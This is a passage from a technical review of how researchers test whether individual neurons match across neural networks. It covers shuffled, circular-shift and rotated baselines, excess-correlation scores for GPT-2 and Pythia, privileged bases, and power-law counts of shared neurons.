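Earlier studies had reported that models become more alike as they grow, even when one processes images and the other text. Correcting for chance similarity largely removed that trend for scores that compare the overall geometry of two layers, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

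Repeating the shuffle gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least this high by chance. With $K$ shuffles, it is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one}}{K + 1},$$

so 199 shuffles can't give a value below 0.005. A p-value for each neuron isn't enough to interpret a match fraction, though. If we call a neuron matched whenever $p \le 0.05$, about 4,900 of 98,304 neurons will pass even if the networks share nothing. A match fraction of 5% would then be no evidence of matching at all.

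### Shuffling tokens, shuffling texts or shifting

Shuffling single tokens destroys the order within each text as well as the link between the networks. Neurons whose activations persist across tokens lose that persistence, so their chance correlations come out too small and the observed correlations look more significant than they are. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) applies this kind of shuffle to random walks, where each value is the previous one plus a random step, to measure how badly the test goes wrong.

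Two alternatives keep neighbouring tokens together. One shuffles whole texts, so that A's activations on one text are compared with B's activations on another. The other, a circular shift, moves all of B's activations along by the same number of positions, and those that pass the end return to the beginning.

| Baseline | What it keeps | What it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle single tokens | Each neuron's activations, relations between neurons in one network | Shared responses, links between neighbouring tokens |
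| Shuffle whole texts | The same, plus the order of tokens within each text | Shared responses to content, but not to position in a text |
| Circular shift | The same, plus the order of the texts | Shared responses to content, and usually to position |

Shuffling whole texts and circularly shifting activations can give different baselines. If two neurons are both active on the first few tokens of any text, they still match after we shuffle whole texts, so this baseline counts their similarity as chance. A circular shift of a few hundred tokens misaligns their activations, so that baseline does not. Neither choice is wrong, but a study should say whether it counts such similarity as chance.

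Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) compared such baselines in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, using brain recordings from 121 people who listened to a story. A model reconstructed features of the speech, such as its loudness over time, from the recordings. Geirnaert and colleagues correlated each reconstruction with the real feature and asked how high the correlation would be by chance.

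- Shuffling single time points gave by far the narrowest range of chance correlations, and so the most false positives.
- Circular shifts within five-second windows gave an average above zero. Loudness changes slowly, so a small shift leaves the two signals partly aligned.
- Pairing each reconstruction with a stretch of speech from elsewhere in the story gave a single peak around zero. Geirnaert and colleagues recommend this method, which corresponds to shuffling whole texts.

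Their practical objection to circular shifts applies mainly to short recordings. They estimate that 100 independent shifts of the loudness signal need more than four minutes of data. Matching studies use millions of tokens, which is enough for many shifts much longer than any text.

Even then, the shifted scores are not independent, since shifts of 5,000 and 5,001 tokens give almost the same result. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020) offers a cautious rule for data whose statistics stay the same over time. It shifts one series by up to $N$ steps in either direction and rejects independence at level $\alpha$ only if the unshifted score is among the top $\alpha(N+1)$. With 100 steps each way there are 201 scores, and at the 5% level the real one has to be in the top five. This rule has half the statistical power of the simpler one, which requires only the top ten.

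### Circular shifts with the matching solved again

Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) combined a circular shift with one-to-one assignment in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, which compares three models that process video, sound and text together. They matched entries of sparse autoencoders, but the procedure would be the same for neurons. For each model, they selected between 184 and 190 entries whose activity followed recordings of people's brains while they watched the sitcom *Friends*. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to match the entries of each pair of models by absolute correlation over 13,383 time points.

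The mean correlation of the matched entries was between 0.51 and 0.53 for the three pairs of models. For the baseline, they shifted one model's activity circularly by every whole number of time points from 670 to 12,713 and ran the Hungarian algorithm again each time. They left out shorter shifts, and longer ones that nearly return the activity to its starting position, because these leave the two series almost aligned. The real means were more than 13 times the highest means from the 12,044 shifts, which were therefore about 0.04.

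Independent, roughly normal data would give a shifted mean of about 0.025 at most. The excess probably comes from sparse activity and the dependence between neighbouring time points, which the formula doesn't account for. Neither effect is large enough here to change the result.

The choice of entries is a bigger concern. Zhang and colleagues selected entries in every model by their correlation with the same brain recordings, which builds in some similarity between the selected sets. A shift removes this similarity along with the rest, so the shifted baseline doesn't account for it. Zhang and colleagues also matched 30 random sets of other entries, and none matched as well as the selected ones. This shows that the selected entries match better than most, but not how much of the difference is due to the selection.

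### Shuffled inputs and untrained networks

Dravid and colleagues searched for neurons shared across families of models and found that, in trained networks, the number of mutual nearest neighbours grew steadily with network size. Larger networks offer more candidates, so they ran two controls to test whether the matching procedure alone could produce this pattern.

For the first control, they shuffled one model's activations across positions (tokens or image patches) and matched the neurons again, using three different shuffles for each pair of models. Only about 20 to 100 pairs remained, with no systematic growth. The smallest networks in the study have about 40,000 neurons, so chance pairs make up at most 0.25% of any network's neurons.

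That is far fewer than the half of all neurons that independent random similarities would give, probably because trained networks contain hubs too.

Dravid and colleagues shuffled single positions, which makes chance correlations too small. This matters less here than in a study that uses a threshold, because mutual nearest neighbours depend on the ranking of the similarities, not their size. But shuffling whole texts might leave somewhat more pairs, since neurons active throughout the same few texts could be paired by chance.

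The second control is the test on untrained networks, which gave few matches and no trend with size in either language or vision models. Unlike shuffling, this test keeps the inputs aligned, so it can detect similarity that exists without training. For example, two untrained networks that receive the same images may both contain neurons that respond to brightness, because any random mixture of pixels does. Such a pair could beat a shuffled baseline even though neither network has learned anything. These pairs were rare, which is good evidence that training produces most of the matches.

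Untrained networks are an imperfect substitute for trained networks that share no features. Their neurons are usually less sparse, which makes chance matches less likely. The shuffled control keeps the trained neurons' sparsity, so the two controls are more convincing together than either is alone.

### When the score itself has a floor

Some similarity measures average above zero even for unrelated units. Mahner and colleagues compared 162 vision models, using 50 dimensions from each, and scored pairs of dimensions by squared cosine similarity. The values on these dimensions are never negative, and cosine similarity, unlike correlation, doesn't subtract the mean, so any two dimensions that overlap at all get a positive score.

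Chance similarity is higher for dimensions that are active on many images. Suppose two unrelated dimensions each equal 1 on a random share $f$ of the images and 0 elsewhere. They are both active on about $f^2$ of the images, so their cosine similarity is about $f^2/f = f$. The squared similarity is about 0.25 at $f = 0.5$ and 0.0025 at $f = 0.05$. A ranking by raw scores would therefore favour dense dimensions, whether or not other models shared them.

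Mahner and colleagues corrected for this by shuffling the rows of one model's table, where each row is an image and each column is a dimension. Each column keeps its values, and therefore its density, but the values are matched to the wrong images. After this correction, a score near 0 means chance agreement and a score near 1 means that the dimension recurs in every model. The 8,100 scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Two independent runs of the analysis on the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions reached only 64% of what was achievable. Untrained networks, random noise and raw pixels all scored close to zero.

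Their 22,248 images came from 1,854 categories, with 12 images in each. Shuffling single images breaks up these categories, much as shuffling tokens breaks up texts. If a dimension has similar values for all 12 images in a category, the effective number of images is closer to 1,854 than to 22,248. The smaller effective number widens the range of chance scores but barely changes their average, so it should matter little for dimensions near the top of the ranking.

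### How much a match proves if it beats this baseline

A correlation well above the shuffled baseline shows that two neurons' responses are statistically related, but not that the neurons do the same job. Because both networks receive the same inputs, a neuron that responds to capital letters is related to one that responds to the start of a sentence, since sentences usually start with a capital letter. With 100 million tokens, even a faint relation of this kind produces a correlation far outside the range expected by chance.

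A correlation above the chance maximum also can't show that the networks share individual neurons rather than the information in a layer as a whole. Suppose A's layer contains 100 uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, and one neuron in B is an equal mixture of all of them. It has a correlation of 0.1 with each. For normally distributed activations on 100 million independent inputs, that is about 200 times the chance maximum, yet the neuron in B has no particular counterpart in A. Any other equal mixture of A's neurons would give correlations just as strong, which is why Gurnee and colleagues subtracted a baseline based on random mixtures rather than shuffled inputs.

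## Do neurons match better than random directions in the same layer?

Suppose again that one neuron in B is an equal mixture of 100 uncorrelated neurons in A, so its correlation with each of them is 0.1. If we replace A's neurons with 100 random directions, each a randomly weighted sum of those neurons, the B neuron's correlation with any one direction varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The best of the 100 directions typically has a correlation of about 0.25, so it matches the B neuron better than any real neuron in A's layer does.

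This comparison, the rotated baseline, tests whether two networks hold the same information in a layer but express it in unrelated coordinates, as if B's layer were a random rotation of A's. If so, a neuron in B should match random mixtures of A's neurons as well as it matches the neurons themselves. The shuffled baseline can't test this because shuffling the inputs also destroys the shared information, whereas mixing the neurons leaves every input in place and changes only the coordinates.

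The neuron basis is the set of directions that individual neurons define. Researchers call this basis privileged if its directions matter more to the network than other directions do.

### The GPT-2 seed study

Gurnee and colleagues based their 2024 study on this baseline. They used five GPT2-small models and five GPT2-medium models. Models of the same size shared an architecture and training data but had different seeds. The researchers chose these conditions to give neurons the best chance of matching, so the result would be a rough upper limit for networks that differ in more ways.

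They correlated every neuron in copy a with every neuron in the other four copies, using 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For the baseline, they put the activations of one layer of a partner network in a table with one row per neuron, and multiplied the table by a square matrix of random numbers from a normal distribution. Each row of the product is a random mixture of the layer's neurons, so a layer of 4,096 neurons gives 4,096 mixtures. They then searched the mixtures from all layers for the best match for each neuron in copy a, as they had searched the real neurons.

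The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\big(r_{im} - b_{im}\big).$$

- The sum runs over the partner networks $m$, which are copies b, c, d and e.
- $r_{im}$ is neuron $i$'s highest correlation with any real neuron in partner $m$.
- $b_{im}$ is its highest correlation with any random mixture in partner $m$.
- Dividing the sum by 4 gives the average difference per partner.

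If a neuron's best correlations in the four partners are 0.85, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.77, and the best mixtures reach 0.20, 0.22, 0.18 and 0.20, the differences are 0.65, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.57. Their mean, the excess correlation, is 0.61. The neuron counts as universal because this is above the arbitrary threshold of 0.5.

They repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M, a language model from another open family:

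| Model | Layers × neurons per layer | Neurons | Share with excess above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 | 4.16% |
| GPT2-medium | 24 × 4,096 | 98,304 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 × 3,072 | 36,864 | 1.26% |

The figure for GPT2-medium is based on Gurnee and colleagues' count of 1,253 neurons. They report 1.23%, which would be about 1,209 neurons, and left that percentage unchanged in the June 2024 journal version. The error doesn't affect their conclusions.

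The choice of partner also made little difference. Gurnee and colleagues found each neuron's best correlation in each partner, then compared the largest of these with the smallest. The gap averaged 0.049 over all neurons and 0.105 over the universal ones. The second figure is more informative, because a neuron with no counterpart anywhere would also get similar scores from every partner. A gap of 0.105 is small for neurons whose excess is above 0.5, so a neuron with a close counterpart in one partner usually has one in the other three.

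The most similar neurons also tended to be at similar depths in the two networks. Many universal neurons respond to something recognizable. The most common type responds to one particular word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 English letters each have a universal neuron that responds to them. Others respond to the previous token, position in the text, grammatical features such as plurals, or topics.

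Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, applied the same score to five GPT2-small models using 5 million tokens. At 300,000 steps, three quarters of the way through training, 11.33% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.4. The share fell by about half or more with each 0.1 increase in the threshold, to 5.71% at 0.5 and 2.41% at 0.6.

Their 5.71% is also higher than the 4.16% that Gurnee and colleagues found for GPT2-small. One likely reason is that Nandan and colleagues applied the threshold to each partner separately, while Gurnee and colleagues averaged over the partners first. A neuron with an excess of 0.55 for one partner and 0.45 for the other three counts in one of four comparisons under the first method and in none under the second. Since many more neurons are just below the threshold than just above it, counting partner by partner raises the share. Nandan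 and colleagues also used fewer tokens, which may have raised the best correlations of sparse neurons. Unfinished training probably doesn't explain the higher share, because the share was still growing, up from 4.74% at 100,000 steps.

### How high can a perfect match score?

Unlike a correlation, excess correlation has a maximum that depends on the layer. Suppose a layer in B has two uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, B1 and B2, and A1 has exactly the same activations as B1. A1's highest correlation with a real neuron is then 1. Rotating B's layer by 45° gives the directions $(B1 + B2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(B2 - B1)/\sqrt{2}$, and the first has a correlation of 0.71 with A1. The excess is 0.29, so a perfect match fails the 0.5 threshold.

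Wider layers leave more room. With $d$ uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, the correlation between A1 and a mixture with random weights $g_1, \dots, g_d$ is

$$\frac{g_1}{\sqrt{g_1^2 + \dots + g_d^2}} \approx \frac{g_1}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The best of $d$ mixtures is the one that gives B1 the most weight. For 4,096 neurons, the largest of 4,096 normal random numbers is typically about 3.65, and dividing by $\sqrt{d} = 64$ gives a baseline of about 0.06. A perfect match therefore has an excess of 0.94, and the 0.5 threshold requires a raw correlation of about 0.56.

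Neurons in real layers are correlated with one another, though, and this can raise the baseline a great deal. Suppose all the neurons in a layer contain some common signal, such as a tendency to be more active early in a text, so that any two of them have a correlation of $c$. A random mixture adds up the common signal from 4,096 neurons with random signs. In some mixtures the signs happen to agree more than usual, and the common signal then dominates the mixture. If $z$ measures this agreement in standard deviations, the correlation between A1 and the mixture is approximately

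$$\frac{c\,z}{\sqrt{c\,z^2 + 1 - c}}.$$

With the best of 4,096 mixtures, $z$ is again about 3.65, which gives these values:

| Correlation between any two neurons in the layer | Baseline | Excess of a perfect match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.32 |

At $c = 0.25$, a neuron that correlates at 0.95 with its counterpart and contains the common signal to the same degree just misses the threshold. At $c = 0.3$, even an identical neuron misses it.

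Excess correlation measures how much the neuron basis contributes to a match, so a low value can mean either that a neuron has no counterpart or that random mixtures of the layer's neurons also correlate with it. If random mixtures reach 0.51, much of the neuron's activation reflects something the whole layer represents, which the baseline is meant to discount. But a researcher who wants to transfer a label from one network to another cares whether the counterpart behaves the same way, and a correlation of 0.95 shows that it does.

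This ambiguity affects a finding by Gurnee and colleagues that neurons active on a very large share of tokens, most of them in the first quarter of the network, have small excess correlations. These neurons may lack counterparts, or they may share a strong signal with their layer, in which case their raw correlations could be high. Reporting the raw correlation and the baseline for each group of neurons would distinguish the two explanations.

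Another remedy is to divide the excess by its largest possible value, which gives $(\rho - b)/(1 - b)$, where $\rho$ is the raw correlation and $b$ the baseline. A raw correlation of 0.95 over a baseline of 0.45 then scores 0.91 instead of 0.50. Gröger and colleagues rescale their whole-layer scores this way after subtracting the chance level. Doing the same for neurons would put all layers on the same scale, but scores would be unstable where the baseline is close to 1.

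### Gaussian matrices and loud neurons

Gurnee and colleagues describe their random matrix as an approximate rotation, but it is far from one. A rotation preserves every length, while a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of normal random numbers stretches some combinations of neurons to twice the typical scale and shrinks others almost to zero. Its individual rows do resemble those of a rotation, since they have almost the same length and any two are nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of 0.016.

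Using a Gaussian matrix instead of a random rotation hardly affects the baseline. Correlation ignores the length of a mixture, and a single row of either matrix points in a uniformly random direction. The matrices differ only in how their rows relate to one another, which has little effect on the best correlation among thousands of rows. Even in a layer of two uncorrelated neurons, the best correlation averages 0.45 over all rotations and 0.41 over all Gaussian matrices. The choice matters more for scores that use all of a layer's directions at once, such as soft matching.

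Unequal variances are a more serious problem. The formula mixes the activations without standardizing them, so neurons with large activations dominate the mixtures. If B1 has ten times the standard deviation of the other 4,095 neurons, and all are uncorrelated, the best mixture reaches a correlation of about 0.50 with B1. A perfect match for B1 then barely passes the threshold, while a perfect match for a lower-variance neuron passes easily. Standardizing every neuron before mixing would remove this difference and make the baseline consistent with the first term of the formula, since a correlation between two real neurons doesn't depend on their scale.

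### Does the baseline grow with model size?

GPT2-medium has 2.7 times as many neurons as GPT2-small, but the percentage of its neurons that are universal is less than a third of GPT2-small's. Gurnee and colleagues suggested one explanation, that the number of universal neurons decreases in larger models, but left the question open.

*From Plato to Aristotle* objects that the maximum subtracted as a baseline may itself grow with model size. Suppose the typical neuron in a small model has a best correlation of 0.60 and a baseline of 0.05, while the typical neuron in a large model has 0.70 and 0.25. The excess falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so the typical neuron in the large model no longer counts as universal, even though its best match is closer. The proposed fix is to compute the share of universal neurons with a baseline that stays the same across model sizes.

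The objection extends a result about scores for whole layers. Calibrating the highest score over all pairs of layers can reverse a trend if the chance level rises faster than the score. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the trend with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, while in the Pythia family the trend remained. Nobody has measured whether the same reversal happens for neurons.

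It may not explain the GPT-2 result. If neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the baseline falls with width, from about 0.065 for 3,072 neurons to 0.057 for 4,096, because each neuron has less weight in a typical mixture. If neurons share a common signal, the baseline depends mostly on the signal's strength and barely on width. A larger model's baseline would therefore rise much only if its neurons were more strongly correlated or had more unequal variances.

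Pythia-160M is better evidence against model size driving the baseline. It has the same number of layers and neurons as GPT2-small, but its universal share is 1.26%, almost the same as GPT2-medium's. Gurnee and colleagues also plotted the raw, baseline and excess correlations of all three models. The curves for GPT2-medium and Pythia-160M nearly coincide, while those for GPT2-small differ.

The cause may be particular to GPT2-small. Gurnee and colleagues found that its neurons' weights are more similar to one another than those in the other two models. Under the best-match rule, several near-copies of one neuron can all match the same partner, which would raise the share.

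The matched share also shrinks in studies without a rotated baseline. Dravid and colleagues counted mutual nearest neighbours between models from different families and found that the count follows $c\,x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the number of neurons and $\alpha$ is between about 0.5 and 0.7. Doubling the number of neurons multiplies the matches by 1.4 to 1.6, so the matched share falls by 19% to 29%. Subtracting a baseline maximum can't explain this fall, because the count doesn't subtract one. The pairing rule could still cause part of it if larger models have more near-copies, which the rule leaves unmatched.

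By that law, a share of 4.16% in GPT2-small should fall to between 2.5% and 3.1% in GPT2-medium. The actual share is 1.27%, a much steeper drop than the law predicts. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different rules and different kinds of model pairs.

The proposed fix subtracts the same number from every neuron's correlation in every model, which is equivalent to raising the threshold on the raw correlation. This makes models of different sizes comparable, but it no longer tests whether neurons match better than random directions.

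### Rotating a layer gradually

Khosla and Williams asked the same question about whole layers. They took a random rotation $Q$ of one network's layer and applied it in small steps, using fractional powers

$$Q^{\alpha} = \exp(\alpha \log Q),$$

where $\exp$ and $\log$ are the matrix versions of these functions. At $\alpha = 0$ the layer is unchanged, and at $\alpha = 1$ the rotation is complete. If $Q$ turns a layer of two neurons by 40°, $Q^{0.5}$ turns it by 20°. At each step they calculated the soft-matching score with the other network. If the neuron basis were arbitrary, turning it further would make no difference.

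The tests used image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For two ResNet20 networks with different seeds, the score was highest for the original neurons and fell steadily as the rotation increased, in both an early and a late layer. The same happened when the two networks had different architectures (ResNet20 and VGG16) or different training sets. The directions that individual neurons represent are therefore partly shared even between networks that differ in architecture or training data.

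Khosla and Williams illustrate the effect with the first layer of AlexNet, where one can look at the weights directly. Most of its 64 filters are recognizable edge detectors. After a random rotation of the layer, they look like noise, although the layer still contains the same information.

This test uses every neuron without a threshold, but an average over a layer doesn't show how agreement is distributed across neurons. If 5% of neurons have an excess of 0.7 and the other 95% have none, the average gap between real neurons and random directions is only 0.035. A small but reliable gap could therefore come from a few neurons with close counterparts.

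*Complete or Sparse* (2026) provides some evidence that this is true of vision models. It compares four networks trained on ImageNet and scores each neuron by how selective its responses are. In all twelve comparisons from one network to another, more selective neurons had higher best correlations. These are raw correlations without a rotated baseline, so they don't show that selective neurons match because of the neuron basis. But they fit the GPT-2 result that universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active.

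### Privileged in one network, shared between two

A layer's neuron basis can be privileged even if no other network has a similar one. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested separately whether bases are privileged and whether they are similar across networks.

For the first, they trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the first layer's values just before the nonlinearity, froze that layer and retrained the later ones. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on. In a network without nonlinearities, the later layers could undo the rotation. Here they couldn't, and accuracy dropped substantially, more so for deeper layers. The drop was about as large as when the same layers were left untrained. One reason is that a ReLU sets negative values to zero, so after a rotation it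 discards different information, which no later layer can recover. The neuron basis is therefore privileged in this network.

Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet20 networks from different seeds, at up to 32 times the standard width, and paired their neurons by optimal one-to-one assignment. The average similarity of the pairs stayed almost constant as the networks got wider and remained far below 1. Two untrained networks scored higher than two trained ones, except at the narrowest widths. Brown and colleagues concluded that networks do not converge to a single basis.

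This need not contradict Khosla and Williams, because the two studies used different baselines. Brown and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones, while Khosla and Williams compared a layer with rotated versions of itself. Untrained neurons respond to simple image properties such as brightness, so many of them probably resemble one another, and each can have a reasonable match. Random mixtures of them would probably match about as well. Trained networks can match less closely than untrained ones and still match better in the neuron basis than in a rotated one.

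Brown and colleagues also found a way to make two networks share a basis. They copied the first few layers of network A into network B, froze them and trained the rest of B from new random weights. Freezing just two blocks considerably raised the similarity of neurons in the later layers, both in a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer on ImageNet. If the first layers share a set of directions, the later layers tend to keep them.

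Merging results can be misleading as indirect evidence that neurons match. After researchers reorder one network's neurons to match another's, the rise in error along the straight line between the two sets of weights shrinks as the networks get wider. This could mean that wider networks have more similar neurons, but the rise in error also shrank with width without reordering, and averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage at greater widths too. Wide networks tolerate noise better, which explains at least part of the improvement.

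The neuron basis is probably privileged because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this on small autoencoders, which compress an image and then reconstruct it. Bird replaced the usual nonlinearity with one that acts along other directions, for example 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons, then swept a cone through the layer's space and counted the activation vectors inside it at each angle. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions and not around the neurons. Before training, they clustered around neither.

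Bird also kept the starting weights, the optimizer and the rest of the training as free of any preferred direction as possible, so the nonlinearity is the most plausible cause. However, the experiment concerns single networks, and two networks could both have activations that lie along their neurons while those neurons represent different features.

### Coordinates without a nonlinearity

If the nonlinearity causes this effect, the effect should be weaker where no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. One such place is the hidden state of a language model, also called the residual stream, which is a running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Its coordinates are therefore not neurons in the sense used so far, but the same rotation test applies to them.

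de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, compared the hidden states of Pythia-160M with those of eleven other language models and of a second Pythia-160M from a different seed. They used 627 sentences. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most correlated coordinate in the other on some of the sentences, and then measured the correlation on the rest. Scoring on new sentences removes the advantage of picking the best candidate, so unrelated coordinates would average zero.

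The original coordinates matched slightly better than random directions on average, and the difference was positive in all twelve comparisons. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original coordinates and 0.25 after a full random rotation, so over 90% of the similarity remained. The gap was 0.021 before rounding, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.016 to 0.027. The two models that differed only in seed had the highest correlation, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

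de Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gives the best match, and the original coordinates fell well short of it. They call the coordinates partially canonical for this reason. Since no nonlinearity sets this basis directly, something else must favour it slightly. They point to operations in the model that act on each coordinate separately, and to Adam, a common training algorithm that adjusts the step size of each weight individually.

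*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Pythia-70m. It applies a sparse autoencoder trained on one seed's hidden states to those of eight other seeds and measures how well each dictionary entry's activations agree between seeds. In the original coordinates, between 0% and 8.3% of the entries had a correlation above 0.5, depending on the place in the network. After a rotation aligning the two models, this rose to between 15.1% and 50.8%. Most of the difference between the seeds' hidden states looks like a change of coordinates, but some difference remains after the rotation, and it is largest just before the output.

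## How much does the reported fraction of matching neurons depend on the method?

Suppose we have compared five neurons in network A with every neuron in network B. For each of the five, we know its best correlation, its rotated baseline and whether the match is mutual. The excess is the best correlation minus the baseline.

| Neuron | Best correlation | Rotated baseline | Excess | Mutual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
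| 1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 | yes |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.55 | no |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.10 | yes |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 | no |

Depending on the rule, the match fraction is anywhere from 20% to 80%:

| Rule | Neurons that match | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation above 0.5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 80% |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | 1, 2, 4 | 60% |
| Excess above 0.3 | 1, 2, 3 | 60% |
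| Excess above 0.5 | 1, 3 | 40% |
| Mutual, and excess above 0.5 | 1 | 20% |

Two of the rules give 60%, but one counts neuron 4 and the other counts neuron 3. Neuron 4 is in a mutual pair, although random mixtures match it almost as well as its partner does. Neuron 3's best match in B is much closer to it than the random mixtures are, but that match is closer to another neuron in A than to neuron 3. Two studies can therefore report the same fraction but count different neurons.

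### The published fractions

Published studies differ in several of these choices at once. All of the studies below use Pearson correlation.

| Study | Networks | Candidates for each neuron | Pairing rule | Baseline subtracted | Threshold | Fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | AlexNet-style, two seeds | Same layer | Best match | None | 0.5 | conv1 83%, conv2 63%, conv3 37%, conv4 8%, conv5 25% |
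| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT2-small, five seeds | All layers | Best match, averaged over four partners | Rotated | 0.5 | 4.16% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT2-medium, five seeds | All layers | Best match, averaged over four partners | Rotated | 0.5 | 1.27% |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia-160M, different seeds | All layers | Best match, averaged over partners | Rotated | 0.5 | 1.26% |
| Nandan and colleagues | GPT2-small, five seeds, training three quarters done | All layers | Best match, each partner separately | Rotated | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 11.33%, 5.71%, 2.41% |
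| Dravid and colleagues | Models from different families | All layers | Mutual nearest neighbours | None | None | A count that grows more slowly than the number of neurons |

The 83% for conv1 is the top of the published range. It comes from Li and colleagues, who report the share of neurons with no match above 0.5 as 17%, 37%, 63%, 92% and 75% from conv1 to conv5. They don't name the pairing rule. Their wording fits best match, which leaves a neuron unmatched when it has no match above 0.5 anywhere in the other layer. If they used one-to-one assignment instead, the best-match fractions would be the same or higher.

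The same method on the same two networks thus matches between 8% and 83% of neurons, depending on the layer. Layer width can't fully explain this range. Conv3 and conv4 both have 384 channels, but 37% of neurons match in conv3 and 8% in conv4. Conv2 and conv5 both have 256 channels, but 63% match in conv2 and 25% in conv5.

A single figure for the whole network would also depend on how one combines the layers. About 35% of all 1,376 channels match, but the average of the five layers' percentages is 43%, because it gives conv1 as much weight as conv4, which has four times as many channels.

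### What the method can account for

The clearest evidence comes from changing one choice while keeping the networks the same, as Nandan and colleagues did with the threshold. At 100,000 training steps, raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 cut the share of universal neurons from 9.58% to 2.00%, a factor of 4.8. At 300,000 steps, the same change cut the share by a factor of 4.7. Training from 100,000 to 300,000 steps raised the share by only about a fifth at each threshold. In these models, then, the threshold affected the share much more than the last two thirds of the training studied.

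The gap between the table's extremes is harder to explain, with Conv1's 83% about 65 times GPT2-medium's 1.27%. Part of this gap comes from comparing one favourable layer with a whole network. AlexNet's 35% over all five layers is still 27 times higher than GPT2-medium's figure, and that remaining gap combines the effects of method with real differences between the networks.

The differences in method don't all change the GPT-2 figure in the same direction. Subtracting a baseline lowers it, because a neuron with a baseline of 0.2 needs a raw correlation above 0.7 to pass. Searching all layers raises it, because a larger pool of candidates can only improve a neuron's best match. The wider search therefore can't be why GPT-2 scores lower.

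The networks also differ in architecture (convolutional against transformer), data (photographs against text) and layer width (96 to 384 channels against 4,096 neurons). Width also changes the rotated baseline. If a layer's neurons are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the baseline is about 0.06 with 4,096 neurons but about 0.25 with 96. An excess above 0.5 would then require a raw correlation above 0.75 in conv1, which has 96 channels, compared with above 0.56 in GPT2-medium. Applying the GPT-2 score to AlexNet would lower AlexNet's fractions, most of all in the narrowest layer, where they are highest. Both kinds of network would need to be scored under both rules to show how much of the factor of 27 would remain.

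The previous section discussed the gap between the two figures for GPT2-small at a threshold of 0.5, 4.16% and 5.71%. That gap is small compared with the effect of moving the threshold by 0.1.

### Shared neurons in models of up to 30 billion parameters

Dravid and colleagues asked how the number of shared neurons changes as models grow. Their language models come from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5 families and have from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters and from 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Their vision models have from 80 million to 5 billion parameters and from 40,000 to 600,000 neurons. Each vision pair consists of an image generator and an image recognizer from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 or Pixio family.

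Dravid and colleagues compared pairs of models of roughly the same size from different families, such as OPT-30B and Qwen2.5-32B. They counted mutual nearest neighbours on about 10 million tokens or 50,000 generated images, without a rotated baseline or a threshold. Repeating this for larger and larger pairs from the same two families gives one curve.

Each curve follows the power law $c\,x^{\alpha}$ from the previous section, where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models. The exponent $\alpha$ was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for every combination of families, in both language and vision.

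If the number of matches grows as the number of neurons to the power 0.6, ten times as many neurons gives about four times as many matches ($10^{0.6} \approx 4$), and the matched fraction falls to about 0.4 times its previous value. For example, if two models with 40,000 neurons each shared 2,000 of them (5%), two models with 400,000 each would share about 8,000 (2%). The number of neurons increases fiftyfold over the whole range of language models, so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 would reduce the matched fraction to between 14% and 31% of its starting value.

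The fits have an $R^2$ of about 0.99, so the line accounts for nearly all the variation in the logarithm of the counts. This is weaker evidence for the shorter curves, because four of the ten have only three model sizes, and a line will usually fit three steadily rising points well. The longest curve, Pythia with OPT, has six. The similar slopes across different families, in both text and images, are more convincing, although the curves aren't all independent, since some combine two comparisons that share a model.

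The number of matches rose steadily with model size except when DINOv3 replaced DINOv2. DINOv3's training adds constraints that keep the statistics of its intermediate representations close to what they were earlier in training, and Dravid and colleagues suspect that this changes how features are spread over neurons. They used the same matching procedure for both families, so the difference must come from the models.

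### Why the count might follow a power law

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model of how a network divides its neurons among features. They rank features by importance and assume that the importance of the feature at rank $r$ is proportional to $r^{-\beta}$, with $\beta$ above 1. Each feature has an isolation score $s_r$, which is the variance it contributes to its best neuron divided by the variance from everything else in that neuron. With a score of 3, the feature accounts for three quarters of the neuron's variance. The network then solves

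$$\max_{s_r \ge 0} \sum_r r^{-\beta} \log(1 + s_r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_r s_r \le \kappa N,$$

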